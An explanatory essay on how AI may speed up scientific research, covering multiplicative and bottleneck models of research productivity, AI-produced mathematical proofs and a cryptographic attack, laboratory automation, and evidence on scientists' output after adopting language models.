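Some research could not easily build up such data, even with more money. A physicist trying to explain a few strange measurements has almost no examples to train a model on. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) contrasts this kind of physics with data-rich biology. An economist may want to know the effect of a policy that only one country has tried. In medicine, it takes ten years to observe whether a drug is safe over ten years.

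Other tasks have no agreed target. Researchers have no standard way to score a research question, and a new theory may look wrong for years before anyone can test it. Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgement to remain essential for such work, particularly where data are scarce.

Many other tasks don't justify the cost and expertise that a specialised tool requires. Building one makes sense for a problem that thousands of researchers share, but not for cleaning a single dataset or planning a single experiment. *This Time Is Different* (2026), which covers 4.8 million papers, found that earlier kinds of AI usually required technical specialists and remained concentrated in certain fields. Generative AI has spread faster and more evenly, because a scientist can use the same language model for many small jobs without training it for each one.

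## Whether general-purpose AI can extend those gains to the rest of research

General-purpose AI might help with the many research tasks that are too small or unusual to get a specialised tool. In 2026 it solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics and computing theory, but it has so far done much less in laboratories.

### Research as four stages

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl divide research into four stages: asking a question, finding an idea that might answer it, designing something specific to test, and testing it. In drug discovery, the question might be how to block a malfunctioning protein. The idea is a way of blocking it, the design is a particular molecule, and the test shows whether the molecule binds to the protein.

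In their model, the productivities of the stages multiply:

research productivity = question × idea × design × test

Productivity in coming up with questions and ideas reflects the chance that a team produces one in a given period. Productivity in design is the chance that a design passes its test, and productivity in testing is the number of tests each scientist can run.

Suppose a team has a 50% chance of finding a good question in a year, and then a 20% chance of finding an idea that might answer it. One design in a hundred works, and each scientist can run 100 tests a year. On average, the team produces 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.1 successful designs per scientist per year.

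If AI raises the share of designs that work from 1% to 10%, output rises tenfold even if testing is no faster, because each success takes a tenth as many tests. If the chance of finding a question starts at 50%, better question-finding can at most double output, because that chance can't exceed 100%. If productivity at any stage is near zero, the whole project's productivity is near zero too.

The formula probably overstates the gains from AI, because it assumes that every test is decisive and that needing fewer tests saves time in proportion. A drug company with better molecules still has to spend years testing the final one in patients.

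### What AI does at each stage

AI can suggest questions by finding patterns people would miss. Agents such as Kosmos search the scientific literature for overlooked links, for example between gene variants and rare metabolic traits. Agrawal and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan, who knew that a defendant's face helps predict whether a judge will release them before trial. Their algorithm altered mug shots to make release more likely, and people then had to put the changes into words. They said the altered faces looked better groomed and fuller.

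There is less evidence that AI can identify research questions worth years of work. People chose the problems behind all the major results described below, in some cases decades ago.

AI has recently become much better at finding ideas. In November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song published a faster algorithm for finding the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had looked for such an algorithm for decades. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three researchers wrote that "the main ideas" were "entirely generated by AI". They checked the ideas and simplified the presentation.

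Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder "Einstein Test". Researchers would train a model only on material from 1911 or earlier and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Oettl wrote in April 2026 that current AI could not. A new physical theory is harder to find than an algorithm for a known problem, because nobody can say in advance exactly what a solution would look like.

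At the design stage, AI can propose molecules, plan experiments and write the code to analyse them. Moran, in *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research 'at expert level' in less time*, reports that Biomni, an AI research assistant from Stanford University, does biomedical research "at expert level" in less time. But choosing the next experiment is still hard for agents. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, tested five agents on 20 real decisions from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. They gave each agent the records available at the time and graded its plan on 20 to 22 criteria, based on what the laboratory decided.

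The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that they had relevant knowledge they weren't using. The scores may understate their ability, because the laboratory's choice was not necessarily the best one and the test's designers reworked any task that an AI passed trivially.

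At the testing stage, AI's usefulness depends on whether the test can run on a computer. An AI model can write a mathematical proof in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the last. Laboratory tests need equipment. Robots now run some experiments around the clock, from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, but the title of Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) suggests that students still have to fix them remotely. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

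### Why the gains could spread

The main reason to expect wider gains is that one model can do many different tasks in a row. It can read the literature, write the code for an analysis, run it and draft the results. It can also operate specialised tools, so a biologist who has never used a protein-structure program could ask it to run one and explain the output. A researcher can describe a goal to Google's AI co-scientist in ordinary language and get back a summary of the literature, hypotheses and suggested experiments.

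General-purpose AI may also connect fields that rarely share ideas. New ideas often combine old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows from 1,023 with ten ideas to more than a million with 20. No scientist can read everything relevant, but a language model has trained on text from nearly every field.

It is less clear that companies would use this ability to pursue more radical ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models companies that choose how distant the ideas they combine are from each other. In the model, distant combinations fail more often but lead to bigger innovations when they work. AI makes every combination easier, especially distant ones.

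But AI helps competitors too. In the model, an innovator earns monopoly profits until somebody replaces its product, so the value of an innovation is:

value = annual profit ÷ (discount rate + yearly rate of replacement)

With a discount rate of 5% and a replacement rate of 5%, an innovation is worth ten years of profit. If AI raises the replacement rate to 20%, that falls to four years. Radical innovations lose the most value because they open up more opportunities for rivals. As AI takes over more research tasks, companies may therefore pursue more ambitious innovations at first, then turn to smaller improvements past some threshold. Knowledge can still grow faster because the smaller innovations arrive more often.

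This reversal depends on radical innovations helping rivals more than incremental innovations do. If both kinds helped rivals equally, more automation would either push companies towards distant ideas or have no effect on that choice. Bazzichi and colleagues also discuss models by the economist Joshua Gans with the opposite order, in which moderately capable AI encourages incremental research and only very capable AI encourages novelty. Economic theory therefore doesn't settle whether AI will make research more novel or more incremental.

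In a model by Agrawal and colleagues, better AI raises productivity more when a larger share of scientists know how to use it. Even a general-purpose tool can spread slowly if only a few people in each laboratory can get good results from it.

### The argument from human judgement

Agrawal and colleagues expect people to remain essential in research for at least the next decade or so because of their judgement, which the paper describes as the ability to see what matters about a situation, both practically and morally. A scientist uses judgement to guess what might explain a strange result, weigh a drug's benefits against its side effects, or suspect that a promising signal comes from faulty equipment.

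They think AI is weakest where data are scarce and strongest at searching large sets of possibilities with plenty of data. Metal-organic frameworks, porous materials whose inventors won a Nobel Prize in 2025, show the difference. Richard Robson got the idea for them by combining the structure of diamond with the attraction between metal ions and molecules. His idea created a vast range of possible materials for AI to search. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech later used 40 million simulations to build a model for finding frameworks that can capture carbon dioxide from air. Critics said the candidates would not bind carbon dioxide well enough, and one wished the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". One of the scientists replied that they had been trying out methods and had not set out to identify new materials conclusively.

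Scientists often can't explain how they make such judgements, which is a good reason to doubt that programmers could write down the rules. But a model that learns from examples doesn't need written rules. Agrawal and colleagues accept this and don't rule out that AI will eventually match human judgement.

AI is also improving quickly at the ARC puzzles, which Agrawal and colleagues use as an example of a judgement task. Solving one means working out a hidden rule from two or three examples. In early 2024, leading models struggled to score above 9%, and by the end of that year OpenAI's o3 had reached 87.5%. Scores fell to the low single digits on a harder version in 2025, but by January 2026 the best system scored 54.2%, close to the individual human baseline of 60%. Agrawal and colleagues still expect a gap to remain across the full range of human judgement, though these scores make that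 less certain.

Slow physical experiments and hard-to-spot errors are separate obstacles. Cells take days to grow however good the scientist's judgement is, and a mistake that looks plausible can waste months of laboratory work before anyone notices it.

### The proofs that VP ≠ VNP

Agrawal and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that a researcher in mathematics "must still act as the primary architect" and provide the intuition that guides AI to a proof. By November, researchers no longer had to do this for some of the field's most important problems.

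On 23 November, Anthropic published a proof of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI published another proof a few hours later. The conjecture is that some formulas cannot be computed efficiently using only addition and multiplication. It is related to, but simpler than, the P versus NP problem, which is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

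The proofs concern a quantity called the permanent of a table of numbers. In a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the permanent is ad + bc, and the better-known determinant is ad − bc. In larger tables, both combine a huge number of products, but some of the products in the determinant are subtracted. Those minus signs make shortcuts possible, so a computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly.

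Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and the AI proofs show that he was right. Anthropic's proof shows that, for an n-by-n table, the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c. This lower bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, such as n¹⁰⁰. The best known method takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, which is far above the bound, so the exact difficulty remains unknown.

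According to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026), an internal research version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. A person supplied the question, and AI did the other three of the four stages.

Experts have described the proofs' originality in different ways. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, writes that both appear to end with diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book", after a much less obvious step that compresses the problem. Neither proof uses the elaborate research programme that mathematicians had built to attack a closely related question. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge thinks the work goes far beyond mathematicians'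 previous techniques. These views are compatible, since a proof can use an old method in a way nobody had managed before.

VP ≠ VNP was one of several such results. Aaronson's blog post of 25 November 2026 also mentions Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers grows roughly as n^2.25. Many experts had expected n². Earlier that month, AI proved a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson writes that old problems are now being solved too quickly for him to cover each one.

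These are major advances in knowledge, but most won't soon change what anyone can build. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, VP ≠ VNP mainly interests complexity theorists for now, and P versus NP is still open. The new network algorithm has little practical effect because the best earlier method was already almost as fast as possible.

### The attack on HAWK

In cryptography, AI has found a weakness that immediately mattered to the designers of HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was meant to be safe from future quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The international team behind it included researchers at Leiden University, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

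In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the strength cuts that work by far more than half. The project took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack put no existing system at risk.

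Anthropic also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Willison (2026) quotes some of the instructions Anthropic's researchers gave the model. One researcher complained that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve", so they don't try. The researchers insisted on a result better than existing attacks and told the model not to switch to a different target.

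Through these instructions, the humans mostly contributed ambition and persistence. Both are part of good scientific judgement, but supplying them takes far less of an expert's time than finding the attack. They may also be fairly easy to automate, for instance by having a second model prompt the first to keep going.

### Results in laboratories

The laboratory results of 2026 are less striking. Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems. But she describes the full cycle, in which AI forms, tests and revises a hypothesis, as "still often anecdotal".

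Google has built a prototype that runs this cycle on real samples. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang Mengran, 2026) describes how its agents design molecules, plan experiments for a liquid-handling robot, read the results and adjust the next round. A continuously updated digital copy of the workbench tracks the robot's arm, the liquid in each container and the supply of pipette tips. Before the robot moves, software checks for problems such as a needle hitting something or a pipette sucking up air.

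In one search for molecules that recognise the protein myoglobin, the system appeared to have found an improved one, but control experiments showed that it did not really recognise the protein. The system changed its design rules, and the next round went better. This is encouraging because the agents used experimental results to correct a mistake, but without the controls they could easily have accepted a false lead. Scientists still review the molecules, check the plans and supervise the robot.

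In other projects, people do the physical work. Zhang mentions that an Anthropic model helped find clues to a new type of enzyme system, which scientists then tested. Such help could save a laboratory a lot of time, but no laboratory result described here is comparable to settling a conjecture that had been open for 47 years.

### How much depends on answers a computer can check

Zitnik's explanation is that checking takes almost no time or money in mathematics, while each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. An AI system can generate thousands of possible steps in a proof and discard the ones that fail, but a laboratory has to pay for every failed test.

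Suppose one in a thousand of an AI system's suggestions is right. Finding a correct one costs about $10 if each check costs one cent, but about $1 million if each check is a $1,000 experiment. To bring this down to $10,000, one suggestion in ten would have to be right. Good judgement about what to try is therefore worth much more in a laboratory than in mathematics, and LabBench suggests that AI agents don't yet have enough of it.

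When results are easy to check, the checks also provide training data. An AI developer can reward a model each time its proof passes, which gives the model clear feedback millions of times. By contrast, Zitnik notes that biomedical systems have to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback.

A proof checker is not essential, however. The researchers behind the network algorithm checked it themselves, and HAWK's designers needed only a day to decide that the attack was serious. In these cases, as with VP ≠ VNP, an expert can check the answer far more quickly than anyone could find it. This is also true of some work outside mathematics, including much of software development.

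Even a perfect check covers only part of what researchers want to know. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem is worth proving. Similarly, a program can pass its tests and still be one that nobody needs. In medicine, a molecule may bind to a protein in a laboratory test even though blocking that protein does nothing for patients. The gains should therefore spread fastest to tasks where passing a quick check is good evidence that the result is what people want.

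### What happened when scientists adopted language models

Most scientists use AI for more ordinary work. The best evidence on the effects comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which studied 2.1 million preprints, papers shared before peer review. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from arXiv (mathematics, physics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science).

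To find out who used AI, the researchers had a language model rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared its word choices with those in the originals. They then looked for the model's typical word choices in newer abstracts. A scientist counted as an adopter from their first paper with clear signs of AI. Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, relative to that of similar scientists who had not adopted AI.

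The gains were largest for people who probably find it harder to write in English. Scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions produced 43% to 89% more papers, depending on the website, compared with 24% to 46% more for scientists with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This suggests that much of the gain came from faster writing.

These figures may overstate the effect. Scientists counted as adopters only once they had posted a paper, so their adoption dates tend to fall in productive periods. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not claim to have shown cause and effect. But the study ended before reasoning models and agents became available, and current tools can do much more than polish a draft.

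The effect on quality is harder to measure. Kusumegi and colleagues used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure of quality. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they did. Expert reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference showed the same pattern.

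This means that sophisticated writing, which used to be a sign of careful work, can now hide a weak contribution. It does not mean that using AI made the research worse. Editors who can no longer rely on the quality of the writing may pay more attention to an author's reputation or university, which would hurt the lesser-known scientists whom AI helps most with writing.

AI also seems to broaden what scientists read. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books there 26% more often, relative to people who came from Google. Scientists who adopted AI also cited slightly newer and less famous work. Hao and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. Both findings could be right, because Hao's study mostly concerns older kinds of AI, and a scientist can read more widely while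 working on a popular problem.

### Why more papers need not mean more knowledge

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to submitting two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This suggests that a few people submitting many papers do not account for all of the growth.

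Some of the extra papers presumably contain useful results that scientists would not otherwise have had time to write up. But authors can also publish more papers without adding much knowledge, by splitting one result into three papers or publishing a minor variation on an old one.

Extra papers can make good research harder to find. Suppose a field produces 500 papers a year, of which 100 are important, and its experts have time to read all 500 carefully. AI then doubles the total to 1,000 and raises the number of important papers to 120. If the experts can still read only 500, and can't tell from the writing which ones to choose, they will find about 60 important papers instead of 100.

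AI could fix this problem if it became good at reviewing. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest it might check papers for faulty methods and for novelty. Proof checkers such as Lean already solve part of the problem in mathematics, because reviewers don't have to spend months looking for a gap in a proof the software has accepted. Surveys and laboratory studies are harder to check from the paper alone, because reviewers can't see whether the researchers collected the data properly.

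### When AI filtering slows innovation

Scientists may respond to the large number of papers by letting AI choose what they read. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, model a possible drawback. In their model, AI condenses existing knowledge into a smaller amount of "refined knowledge", which people combine into new ideas. People have few ideas to combine if there is too little refined knowledge, and can't take it all in if there is too much.

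They write research productivity as:

research productivity = F × exp(a × u − b × u²)

Here u is the logarithm of the amount of refined knowledge relative to a reference level, F is a constant, a measures how much extra knowledge helps people find ideas, and b measures how much it overloads them. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, productivity peaks at about 2.7 times the reference amount of knowledge, where it is 65% higher than at the reference level. At 7.4 times the reference amount, productivity is back to where it started.

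Faster progress in AI helps if people have far too little refined knowledge or more than they can handle. Mi and colleagues call the range in between the "AI trap". People in this range could still use more knowledge, but faster AI progress leaves them with less, because AI discards things that would later have proved useful. Each researcher then becomes less productive.

Mi and colleagues give the example of grooved surfaces, which engineers designed for space shuttle runways and later used to make roads less slippery. A filter built for road engineers might have left out research on spacecraft. General-purpose AI could reduce this risk if it also searches other fields. The wider reading that Kusumegi and colleagues found suggests that it might.

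In the model, faster AI progress raises long-run economic growth even in the trap, because more people move into research. This result follows largely from the model's assumptions, which tie long-run growth directly to how fast AI improves. Mi and colleagues do not estimate whether any real field is in the trap.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that only people can come up with new ideas. That was a common view when the paper came out in January 2026. By November, Khanna and his co-authors were crediting AI with the main ideas in their algorithm. If AI can combine ideas itself, it matters less how much a person can take in, although a useful connection would still be lost if the AI missed it too.

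## How unautomated tasks limit the speed of research

AI can suggest a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but somebody still has to carry them out. A task that limits the whole project because AI has not sped it up is a bottleneck, which some economists call a weak link. In Jones's 2025 model of bottlenecks, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how well they do them, and how much the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

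### Averaging fast and slow tasks

Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, reading papers and running experiments. The team starts at speed 1 on both, and AI then speeds up the reading. The project's speed is an average of the two speeds, and how much it rises depends on the kind of average.

| Reading speed (experiments stay at 1) | Arithmetic average | Geometric average | Harmonic average |
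|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 5,000.5 | 100 | 1.9998 |

The arithmetic average of two speeds, x and y, is the usual kind <!-- -->of average and equals their sum divided by two. The geometric average is the square root of their product. The harmonic average is two divided by the sum of 1/x and 1/y.

The average speed over equal distances is the harmonic average of the individual speeds. Someone who walks half of a route at 4 km/h and drives the other half at 100 km/h averages only 7.7 km/h. An infinitely fast car would raise that only to 8 km/h, because the walk would still take just as long.

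A single formula, the generalised mean, covers all three averages:

average = ((x^θ + y^θ) ÷ 2)^(1/θ)

This is the arithmetic average when θ (theta) is 1 and the harmonic average when θ is −1. It approaches the geometric average as θ approaches 0. The further θ falls below zero, the closer the average gets to the smaller number, so a lower θ means stronger bottlenecks.

### What perfect machines would achieve

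Jones applies the same formula to a continuum of tasks, so that machines can do any share of them:

rate of progress = A × (average of r^θ across all tasks)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output of a task, and A covers everything else, including how existing knowledge affects the search for new knowledge. Machines do some tasks and people do the rest. "Machines" includes microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory has a fixed budget and uses a machine for a task only if the machine produces more per dollar than a person would. The laboratory then divides the budget among tasks to make the fastest progress.

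In Jones's main example, θ is −1 and machines account for a third of spending. With θ at −1, the formula becomes A divided by the average of 1/r. A task with low output has a high 1/r, so 1/r measures how much that task slows the project down. When a laboratory divides its budget optimally, each group of tasks has the same share of the slowdown as of spending, so machine tasks cause a third of the slowdown.

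If the machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, their third of the slowdown disappears and two thirds remain, so progress becomes 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also spend the third of its budget that went to machines on labour instead. This buys 1.5 times as much labour for the remaining tasks, which speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5. Together, the two effects make progress 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast.

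The general rule, when θ is −1, is:

maximum gain = 1 ÷ (share of current spending on tasks that do not improve)²

But AI can't replace every machine. If it covers only half of the machine tasks, five sixths of current spending is on tasks that don't improve, so the maximum gain is 1 ÷ (5/6)², or 1.44 times.

Half of this effect depends on hiring more people. One laboratory can hire at the going wage, but if every laboratory tried to hire at once, they would mostly bid up researchers' pay until more people had trained. With a fixed number of researchers, infinitely good machines would raise progress by a factor of only 1.5. Jones assumes that hiring more researchers doesn't change wages, because research is only about 3% of the economy. That seems reasonable for a single company, but less so for a whole country in the short run, since training a researcher takes years.

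More realistic improvements have smaller effects. If machines become k times as productive at their present tasks, the formula gives:

gain = 1 ÷ (2/3 + 1/(3√k))²

Making machines 10% better raises the rate of progress by about 3%, and making them 100 times better roughly doubles it. By that point, machines account for only about 5% of spending, so another 10% improvement adds 0.5%.

### Why breadth matters more than brilliance

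Progress can speed up much more if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. The table shows the maximum gains, with θ still at −1. Jones gives the figures 2.25, 1.44, 4 and 225, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Share of human tasks AI takes over | All machine tasks become infinitely productive | Only half of the present machine tasks do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25× | 1.44× |
| 25% | 4× | 2.25× |
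| 50% | 9× | 4× |
| 90% | 225× | 18× |
| 100% | No limit | 36× |

If AI takes over 25% of human tasks, for example, people still do the other 75%. Human work accounted for two thirds of spending, so the remaining tasks made up half of the original budget, and the maximum gain is 1 ÷ (1/2)², or 4 times.

The right-hand column is probably more realistic, because it leaves a sixth of the budget for things that AI does not improve, such as buildings and materials. These costs lower the maximum gain by more as AI takes over more of the human tasks, from 44% when it has taken over a quarter of them to 92% when it has taken over 90%.

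Automating more research tasks can speed up progress more than making machines much better at the tasks they already do. Jones assumes for illustration that machines now do half of all research tasks. Making them 100 times as productive at those tasks would double the rate of progress. If they instead became only ten times as productive but also took over half of the tasks humans now do, progress would be 4.1 times as fast. If they took over 80% of the tasks humans now do, it would be 9.6 times as fast.

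Jones uses this to test some of the more dramatic predictions about AI. He defines "transformative" AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast, roughly the increase in economic growth that the industrial revolution brought. In his example, AI would have to take over about half of all research tasks to achieve this, however good it was at them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI working far faster than people. If most research tasks can't be done on a computer, even these AIs could not make progress ten times as fast. Jones thinks progress 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast may be much more feasible, and would still matter enormously in the long run.

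### How strong are the bottlenecks?

All of these numbers depend heavily on θ. The exponent in the rule for the maximum gain is 1 − 1/θ, which equals 2 when θ is −1. If AI does 90% of human tasks and all machine tasks become infinitely productive, the maximum gain is 37 times when θ is −3, 225 times when θ is −1, and 3,375 times when θ is −0.5.

The most direct estimates come from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who used differences between the people on research teams to estimate θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one.

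Such data can reveal θ. In a simplified example, one researcher's work usually scores 1 for impact and another's usually scores 9. If their joint work typically scores 5, their abilities combine as an arithmetic average. If it typically scores 1.8, they combine as a harmonic average, and the weaker partner's ability matters most.

These estimates may not carry over to AI. Jones acknowledges that they rely on differences between people rather than machines, though he thinks the same method could work for both. One problem is that no human team includes someone a million times faster than their colleagues, so the data can't show what happens when a machine is that much faster.

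People also differ from tasks. A weak colleague may do several tasks badly and take up other people's time, while a slow laboratory test does neither. Researchers also choose their partners, and if strong scientists save their best ideas for strong collaborators, mixed teams will look worse than they should and bottlenecks will seem stronger than they are. But AI could make bottlenecks worse if people have to spend a lot of time looking for its mistakes.

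Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, is another argument for a θ of −1. It describes how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. A program that spends 10% of its time on a part that can't be sped up will never run more than ten times as fast. The overall speed is a harmonic average of the speeds of the parts, weighted by each part's share of the original running time.

Amdahl's law is exactly right for steps that have to happen one after another, but researchers can overlap or skip some steps. The law also leaves out any gain from moving money to the slow steps. In Jones's main example, it accounts for the first 1.5 but not the second.

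Jones's third argument is that researchers already have machines that are almost infinitely better than people at important tasks. His example, in his 2026 talk, was running a regression, a standard way of measuring relationships in data. A computer can analyse a million observations in seconds, while doing the calculations by hand would take him a lifetime and he would make mistakes. Economists spend much of their time on data analysis, but their understanding of the economy has not obviously advanced ten times as fast since statistical software arrived. They still need good questions, suitable data and a convincing way to separate cause from effect.

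The example makes weak bottlenecks implausible, but it doesn't determine the value of θ. Jones says it is unclear how to measure progress in economics. The remaining questions may also have become harder, which would hide some of the benefit of computers.

A better approach would be to measure θ directly for AI. Jones suggests starting with tests such as PaperBench, in which AI models try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. The test divides this work into 8,316 tasks that graders can mark separately. Researchers could vary how much AI or human help each task gets and see how the final result changes. The usual test score isn't enough because it is an arithmetic average, which can be high even when a few failed tasks ruin the whole result, just as a rocket with 2% of its parts missing may not fly.

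### Which fields could speed up most

AI should speed up research most in fields where nearly all the work happens on a computer. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (Hermle, Jones, Althoff et al., 2026) divides research into 7,262 tasks across 34 fields. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), the report estimates that current AI could take over 27% to 52% of the researcher hours in a new study, depending on the field, with a median of 38%.

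The report then uses an economic model to estimate how much more research each field could produce with the same budget. The table gives the results reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026).

| Field | Wide adoption of present AI | AI does all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02× | 15–16× |
| Computer science | 1.96× | 15–16× |
| Chemistry | 1.41× | 3–4× |

These are scenarios, and nobody has observed gains of this size. A simple calculation suggests that the first column is at least plausible. If AI did 27% of researchers' work without taking any of their time, and they spread the saved time evenly over their other tasks, output would rise to 1.4 times its original level. If AI did 52%, output would rise to 2.1 times that level.

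The gains are smaller in chemistry, biology and materials science because researchers in these fields spend about 40% of their time on physical work. The estimates for these fields may still be too high, because the model does not fully account for the cost of equipment and materials. In Jones's simpler model, with θ at −1, AI that did all the non-physical work perfectly could multiply output by up to 6.3 if labour were the only cost, but only by up to 2.8 if a third of the budget went on equipment and materials that AI didn't improve.

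Scientists do not yet use AI as widely as these scenarios assume. Generating ideas and hypotheses, which the scientists in Anthropic's survey considered most important for discovery, accounted for only 4.2% of research sessions with Claude and 2.1% with Claude Code. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) similarly found that, among 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT, reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. These scientists also followed up on about a third of requests, for example to ask for a correction or clarification, so they still did some of the work themselves.

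The best experimental evidence comes from social science, where much of the work is done on a computer. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers gave Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. Over the next six months, the social scientists began 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers than it did.

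This fits the idea that bottlenecks can remain even when research needs no laboratory. Someone still has to decide whether a result is interesting, respond to criticism and finish the paper. But six months is a short time to complete a study. Offering people Claude Code also only modestly increased how many of them used AI. For data analysis, 42% of those offered it used AI, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect on someone who went from no AI to heavy use could be much larger.

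**Software** development has few physical steps, but people still review code and decide what to release. This may be why Demirer and colleagues found that commits increased much more than releases. AI could take over more of these tasks as it improves, because they don't require physical work.

**Mathematics** may have the fewest bottlenecks of any field. People supplied little more than the question for the proof of VP ≠ VNP. Mathematicians still need time to understand a proof before they can use its methods elsewhere, but this may not slow AI systems much if they can build on each other's proofs directly.

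**Drug development** has a different kind of bottleneck, because some steps take years no matter how much a company spends. Jones's model covers what a budget can buy but not waiting time. A company with ten times as many good molecules could run more trials at once, if it had the money and the patients. It might then produce more drugs each year, but the first would not arrive sooner unless the trials became shorter.

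**Particle physics** has both kinds of work. Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to do a "nine-loop" calculation of how particles scatter in a simplified theory. Each extra loop makes the answer more precise but much harder to compute. Physicists knew how to approach the nine-loop problem, but it seemed to need too much computation. Claude did it about a month later, as von Hippel (2026) describes in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*. Experimental physicists, by contrast, need detectors and accelerators to find out which theories describe the real world.

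In comments on Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall points out that computers vastly improved some key tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the important ones. New tools can also create new work for people, such as deciding what to look for in the extra data, so the list of human tasks doesn't necessarily get shorter.

### Reorganising research around the slow step

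The main objection to Jones's model is that it assumes the list of tasks is fixed. If experiments are slow, a laboratory can try to get by with fewer, replace some with simulations, or use robots to run them.

Research could be much faster if it needed fewer experiments. The disagreement between Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's model and Jones's is largely about whether good thinking can substitute for experiments. In Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's model, θ is 0, so the productivities of the stages multiply, as in a geometric average, and better designs can make up for slow testing. In Jones's model, θ is −1, and better designs soon stop helping because the testing still has to be done.

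AI can clearly help researchers make better choices in some searches, such as the search for new antibiotics. But once a company has chosen a drug, it still needs trials to show that the drug is safe. Better choices help at this stage only if fewer trials fail as a result.

Simulations and predictions can also replace some experiments, but researchers may not use them that way. Hill and Stein found that biologists kept solving protein structures by experiment at about the same rate after AlphaFold was released.

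Robotic laboratories can automate the physical work of experiments. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) review systems in which AI plans experiments for robots and analyses the results, so that each result can guide the next experiment. They expect people to remain central to choosing problems, judging results and taking responsibility for them.

Jones's formula can be used to estimate roughly how much such laboratories could add. If 40% of researchers' work in a laboratory science is physical, labour is two thirds of costs, and AI already does all the non-physical work perfectly, the maximum gain is 2.8 times. If robots took over half of the physical work at negligible cost, the maximum would rise to 4.6 times. If they took over all of it, the maximum would be 9 times, because a third of the original budget would still go on equipment and materials.

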